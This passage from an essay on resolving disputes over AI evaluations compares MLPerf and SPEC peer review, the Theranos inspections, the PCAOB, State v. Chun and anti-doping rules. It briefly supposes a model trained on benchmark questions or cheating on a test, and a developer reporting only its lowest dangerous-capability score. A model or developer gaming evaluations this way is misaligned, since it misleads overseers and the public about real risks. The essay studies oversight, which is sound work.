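An umpire settles a dispute by measuring again, whereas industry committees, regulators and courts usually examine how the original evaluator ran the test and may never run their own. They can therefore rule on questions that a new measurement would leave open, such as whether a shortcut broke the rules. How well they do this depends on their access, expertise, independence and speed, and on whether their rulings are binding.

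### Rivals who check each other's work

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. The industry association MLCommons organises it, and companies test their own systems, then use the results in their advertising. Competitors do most of the checking. Under the rules that MLCommons had in about 2024, a round took roughly four weeks:

1. All companies submit their code, logs and system descriptions by the same deadline. Every submitter can then inspect everyone else's code and results, which the public can't yet see.
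2. Each company must review at least one other submission. MLCommons pairs companies by how many results they submitted, so large submitters tend to review each other.
3. A company that finds a fault files an objection within a week, citing the lines of code and the rule they break.
4. The accused company responds. If the review committee can't reach what the rules call "grudging consensus", the submitters vote, with one vote per company.
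5. If the committee upholds the objection, the company fixes its code. If the committee rejects the fix, it can ask the company to withdraw the result or move it to a division with looser rules.

The planned calendar for one 2022 round, for example, set submission for 5 August and publication for 31 August.

Rivals are good at finding faults because they have written code for the same benchmark and know which shortcuts are tempting. They also improve their position by exposing a competitor's shortcut. And they can read their competitors' code, whereas Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had run o3-mini on FrontierMath.

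MLCommons lets a company vote on objections to its own results because competitors vote too, and describes the system as a balance of interests. This is reasonable with 20 submitters, when the accused company has 5% of the votes. It would work less well for frontier AI, because if five developers voted, the accused one would need only two allies to win.

MLPerf also audits results. According to *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets remote access to the company's system, or at least watches a shared screen while the company's staff type the commands. The auditor checks the hardware and software, chooses which benchmarks to rerun, and compares the new results with the submitted ones. By convention, a difference of more than 2% is material.

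One of the suggested checks would suit AI evaluation. To test whether a system is using stored answers, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing part of a layer. A system that actually runs the model should be about as fast as before but give inaccurate answers. If the answers stay accurate, they probably didn't come from the model. An AI evaluator could similarly change the numbers in a mathematics problem and see whether the model still gives the old answer.

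The rules are more lenient in other respects. The committee may waive a fault that affects performance by less than 2%, as long as the company corrects it in future rounds. After publication, the rules appear to call for action only if fixing the fault would reduce performance by more than 5%. A company that gained 4% by breaking a rule would probably have to correct the fault if a rival noticed it during the review, but could keep the result if the rival noticed it after publication. Deliberations are confidential, and only MLCommons members can object after publication.

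MLCommons enforces its decisions mainly through its trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that uses an MLPerf benchmark without submitting the result for review to disclose that the result is unverified. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate when they want to advertise a high score, but it would have little effect on a developer that would rather not publish how well its model can break into computer networks.

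### The Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit whose members include many computer makers. Its CPU 2017 benchmarks measure how fast a computer runs programs based on real applications. The tester supplies the compiler, which translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC assumes that testers are honest and employs no independent auditor, but it encourages testers to submit their results for peer review (SPEC, 2020).

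SPEC allows testers to use compilers that make programs run faster, but only if the improvement helps a class of programs larger than the benchmark itself. SPEC acknowledges that it is sometimes hard to tell a general improvement from one aimed only at its benchmarks.

In February 2024, SPEC began adding a note to many results from computers with Intel processors, as ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark program's code and data to speed up that program in a way that would rarely help others. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites a reported gain of up to 9% in the overall score. That score is a geometric mean across ten programs, so one program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by 9% (1.09¹⁰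 = 2.37).

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* found that a newer computer, tested with a compiler version that lacked the optimisation, was faster than an older one on nine of the ten programs but much slower on the tenth. That outlying result was a visible sign of the problem. Anyone comparing AI models could look for the same pattern, since a model that does far better on one benchmark than on similar ones may have trained on its questions.

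SPEC did not apply its usual penalty, although headlines called the results invalid. It normally replaces a published score that breaks the rules with "NC", for non-compliant, and explains why (SPEC, 2024). In this case it left the scores visible for historical reference and said it would no longer publish results that used the optimisation. This may have been fair to server makers such as HPE, which had used Intel's compiler and may not have known what it did, but a buyer who looked only at the scores would still see the inflated ones.

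The ruling also came late. The affected versions of the compiler dated from 2022 and early 2023, and Intel had already removed the optimisation by the time SPEC added the notes. SPEC had passed more than 2,600 of these results through peer review, which typically takes two weeks. Reviewers could see which compiler and settings a company had used, but they would have had to study the compiler's output to notice what it did to one program.

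SPEC's procedure has some advantages over MLPerf's. The main reviewer of a result should not be a company that supplied technology for it, and a submitter can appeal the committee's decision to a steering committee and then to the board. However, by default a committee needs more than two-thirds of the votes to pass a motion, so three of nine voting members can block a finding of non-compliance.

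One SPEC rule would have been particularly useful in the FrontierMath dispute. If a company publishes a score without review, any member can request a full description of how it got the score, and the company has ten working days to provide the description, which then becomes public. Epoch AI would have learned within two weeks what time limit and harness OpenAI had used for o3-mini.

### When rivals want the same thing

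A company has a reason to expose a rival's shortcut only if it doesn't use the same one. Suppose a shortcut adds ten points to a model's score. If one of three developers uses it, the other two will object. If all three use it, the ranking stays the same and none of them gains by complaining, although the public sees three scores that are ten points too high.

Safety tests make this problem worse. A developer might like a regulator to hold back a competitor's model, but the same strict test could hold back its own model a few months later, so all the developers could be better off with an easy test. They would still catch a competitor that cheated on it, which would make the process look rigorous.

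It would therefore make sense to let rivals look for faults but give other people more say over the rules. MLCommons already does some of this. An advisory board normally has to approve a new benchmark, and its working groups generally try to get opinions from outside the submitting companies. The Frontier Model Forum could organise a similar review among AI developers, with independent evaluators voting on the rules. Its members would have to show each other their harnesses and transcripts, which they would probably resist for tests of hacking or biological weapons.

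### Theranos and the laboratory inspectors

A regulator can demand evidence that competitors and outside testers would not see. The blood-testing company Theranos sold tests that needed only a few drops of blood from a finger, but kept its methods secret.

*Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compared Theranos with two large, established laboratories, LabCorp and Quest. In July 2015, 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, gave blood four times within six and a half hours. The first and last draws came from a vein, and the researchers divided them between LabCorp and Quest. In between, each person had a finger-prick test at each of two Theranos outlets. Every sample should have produced 22 measurements.

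| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per person | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Possible measurements | 2,640 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Missing | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Outside the laboratory's own normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

A healthy person would therefore have received about 2.7 abnormal results from a full set of Theranos tests, compared with 1.8 from LabCorp and 1.7 from Quest. Results for 15 of the 22 measurements differed significantly between the services, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and collection times. Theranos's results mostly agreed with those of the other two services, except for cholesterol and other blood fats.

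Theranos attacked the study as flawed. The design was quite strong, since repeated samples from the same people separate differences between laboratories from changes in a person's blood. But Kidd and colleagues had no reference method to show which laboratory was right. Each laboratory also used its own normal ranges, so Theranos could have reported more abnormal results even with accurate measurements, if its ranges were too narrow.

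The researchers treated each laboratory as a black box, to imitate the position of a doctor who orders a test, so they could see that the results differed but not why. One of them, Eric Schadt, noted in Medical Xpress (2016) that the differences had occurred despite certification and proficiency standards.

By the time the study appeared in March 2016, inspectors from CMS, the federal laboratory regulator, had visited Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California. They could read its quality-control records and question its staff. In October 2014, 29% of the quality checks on the company's own devices had fallen outside the acceptable range. The laboratory had also given 81 patients results from a blood-clotting test whose quality checks were failing. Doctors use that test to set doses of blood thinners, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or serious bleeding.

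Theranos's staff had released results after failed quality checks, which no comparison of results could have shown. In January 2016, CMS told the company that the problems put patients in immediate jeopardy. In May, Theranos withdrew two years of results from its devices, and in July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate.

An earlier inspection, in late 2013, had found only minor problems, reportedly because Theranos did not show the inspector the room that held its own devices. In 2015 CMS had a complaint from Erika Cheung, a former employee who knew what was wrong. An AI regulator with access to every log at a large developer would have far more material to search than the CMS inspectors did, so it would need similar tips. Employees who provide them would need legal protection.

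The equivalent records at an AI developer would include failed runs, discarded scores and messages about which result to publish. They could show, for example, that a developer had run a dangerous-capability test five times and reported only the lowest score. An evaluator who saw only the published score could not find this out by testing the model.

CMS could also order a laboratory to correct its faults and return to check that it had. The Belfer Center researchers who looked for public responses to AI evaluations compared evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance. They concluded that AI companies' responses could be more consistent if there were formal mechanisms for getting access, responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. Theranos shows why verification and follow-up matter. A company that disputes every criticism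 is unlikely to fix its faults unless someone checks.

### Who checks the evaluators?

If evaluators had to be accredited, a developer could also complain about an evaluator to the body that accredited it. Customers who dispute a laboratory's result can already do this, normally after complaining to the laboratory itself. The accreditation body can examine whether the laboratory followed its own method, order improvements and suspend the accreditation, but it doesn't usually retest the sample or issue a new result.

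An accreditation body could reasonably suspend an AI evaluator for losing half its transcripts, but the developer's model might still have the dangerous capability that the evaluator reported.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The nonprofit could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also recommend paying for independent studies of how good AI audits are and publishing the results.

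Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing them. It inspects the largest firms every year, but reviews only some of their audits. In 2023, the PCAOB found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The PCAOB judges how the auditor worked, and leaves the accounts themselves to the company and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The 46% figure therefore doesn't show how many companies published wrong accounts.

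An AI version of the PCAOB could decide whether an evaluator had kept proper records or accepted improper payments. It would be much less useful for deciding whether 55% or 64% was the right score. It would probably also be too slow for a dispute about a release, because the PCAOB examines audits after they are finished.

Firms can gain influence over the body that oversees them. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees, some of whom were moving to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG used the lists to improve the records of those audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC.

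The risk would be greater in AI, where few people have the skills to oversee evaluators and developers can pay those people far more. The PCAOB has some protections worth copying. Only two of its five board members may be accountants, and most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers. A similar fee on developers, set by law, would stop a developer from cutting the overseer's budget after an unwelcome decision.

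An overseer that waited for complaints would also hear mostly from developers, who have lawyers and a strong motive to complain about evaluators who report alarming results. When an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk will probably never know. The overseer should therefore inspect a random sample of evaluations, including the reassuring ones.

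### A court examines a breath tester

In *State v. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether the Alcotest 7110, which police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath, was reliable enough to convict people on its readings. Twenty defendants argued that nobody could trust the readings without examining the device's source code, which the manufacturer, Draeger, had kept secret.

The court took up the case in December 2005 and appointed a retired appeals judge as special master, to hear evidence and report back. After his first report, the court sent the case back so that experts could examine the code. An outside firm working for the defendants reported thousands of possible errors, while one working for Draeger found the code reliable. Both sides agreed on one real fault, which could produce a wrong reading when a driver gave a third breath sample.

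In March 2008, about 27 months after it took up the case, the court allowed prosecutors to use the readings under certain conditions:

- Draeger had to correct the fault.
- Police had to recalibrate the devices every six months instead of once a year.
- Prosecutors had to give defendants the main calibration records.
- Two readings from the same driver had to agree more closely than before.
- The minimum breath sample for women over 60 became 1.2 litres instead of 1.5, because many could not blow hard enough to provide more.

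An umpire who only remeasured a few breath samples would probably have missed the programming fault, and could not have ordered anyone to change the calibration schedule. The court could obtain the code and question witnesses under oath. It lacked technical expertise, but the special master had months to learn from experts on both sides.

The court still relied on other people to carry out its conditions. Police had to check a temperature with an approved thermometer whenever they calibrated a device. In 2016 the state accused a police sergeant of skipping this check, and in 2018 the same court ruled that more than 20,000 readings from the affected devices were inadmissible.

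The long inquiry was worthwhile because police across the state used the same device for years, so one ruling applied to thousands of cases. Few AI models stay in use that long. If a court had taken up METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day it was published and worked at the same pace, it would rule in September 2028. A court could more usefully examine a benchmark or harness that evaluators expect to use for several years, particularly if a law makes a developer's obligations depend on it.

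The bodies in these cases have quite different strengths:

| Body | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf committee | All submitted code | High | Low, though rivals check each other | About 4 weeks | Refuses to publish a result |
| SPEC | Settings, but not everything a compiler does | High | Low to moderate | 2 weeks for a normal review, far longer for the Intel case | Removes a score or adds a note |
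| CMS | Records, staff and equipment | High | High | About 10 months from complaint to revocation | Closes a laboratory |
| PCAOB | Auditors' records | High | Moderate | Usually after the audit is finished | Fines or bars an auditor |
| New Jersey Supreme Court | Source code and sworn evidence | Borrowed from experts | High | 27 months | Excludes evidence and imposes conditions |

### What happens until there is a ruling?

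During the 27 months of *State v. Chun*, courts postponed thousands of drink-driving cases, or convicted the drivers and put their sentences on hold. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that an AI model has a dangerous capability and the developer appeals, somebody has to decide whether the developer can release the model in the meantime.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a new kind of audit, in which outside auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to check that they understand it. They would have to answer without using AI. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work. The company could appeal to a review board, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal unless the company fixed the problem or the board changed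 the finding.

Bodkin and colleagues also try to prevent delay from helping the company. If its staff don't attend the audit meeting in time, the work goes on hold, as it would if they had failed. On appeal, the board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the staff could study before a second one.

Anti-doping rules favour the tester too, but at a different stage. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a hearing panel presumes that an accredited laboratory analysed an athlete's sample properly. The athlete can rebut this presumption by showing that the laboratory departed from the international standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result. The anti-doping authority must then prove that the departure did not cause it.

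This presumption affects who wins at the hearing, whereas the rule Bodkin and colleagues propose affects only what happens before a decision. A review board could keep a pause in force during an appeal and still require the auditor to prove the finding. Anti-doping authorities also suspend many athletes before a hearing, so an innocent athlete can miss an Olympic Games. An athlete can ask the laboratory to test the second half of the sample, and if the second test doesn't confirm the result, the suspension normally ends.

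AI evaluators haven't yet earned the presumption that anti-doping laboratories enjoy. Those laboratories need accreditation, follow standard methods and regularly receive test samples, some of them disguised as athletes' samples. AI evaluators have no comparable scheme for measuring how often they are wrong. For now, it would be fairer to place the burden of proof on whichever party holds the relevant evidence. If the developer says its server was faulty, it should produce the server logs. If the developer says the model cheated, the evaluator should produce the transcripts.

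The case for keeping a restriction in force doesn't depend on such a good record, because the restriction is temporary. It depends on what each mistake would cost:

| | The evaluator's finding is right | The evaluator's finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction stays during the appeal** | The public is protected | The developer loses income and customers lose a useful model |
| **Restriction lifts during the appeal** | The public faces the hazard | No harm from the delay |

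Suppose the finding is 60% likely to be right. An unnecessary restriction would cost the developer and its customers $20 million a week, while releasing a model with the hazard would cause an average of $50 million of harm a week. The expected cost of keeping the restriction is 0.4 × 20, or $8 million a week, and that of lifting it is 0.6 × 50, or $30 million. The restriction should stay unless the probability that the finding is right falls below 20/70, or about 29%.

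These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe this precisely, but they show why speed matters. If a decision took four weeks, as at MLPerf, keeping the restriction in the meantime would have an expected cost of $32 million. If it took as long as the New Jersey court did, the expected cost would be more than $900 million, though keeping the restriction would still be the better choice. By the time such a court ruled, the developer would have replaced the model, so the temporary rule would in effect have decided the dispute.

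The temporary rule also determines who benefits from delay. A developer that can release the model during an appeal has a strong incentive to prolong the case, and it can usually afford to. If the restriction stays in place, the developer will want a quick ruling and will probably hand over its evidence sooner. This is the strongest reason to prefer the rule in Bodkin and colleagues' proposal.

The main objection is that any evaluator could then block a model by mistake. If five evaluators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will block a harmless model. A developer might respond by refusing access to evaluators it considers too cautious.

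US law on medical laboratories offers a compromise. CMS must normally offer a laboratory a hearing before suspending its certificate, but it can act first if there is an imminent and serious risk to human health. For AI, an independent reviewer could spend a few days checking the transcripts for obvious faults, such as a broken task or the wrong checkpoint. If the reviewer found none and the evaluation's finding concerned severe harm, the restriction would stay until the ruling, but it should be as narrow as possible. For example, a developer whose model gave dangerous advice about viruses could block biology requests for a month and still sell the model to programmers.

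Disputes over a leaderboard or a mathematics score don't justify any restriction on release. Both sides can publish their numbers, with a note that the result is disputed. Disputes over publication need more care, because nobody can take back a trade secret or instructions for an attack once they are public. Until someone rules, the evaluator should be free to say that it has an adverse finding and that the developer objects, while withholding the disputed details.
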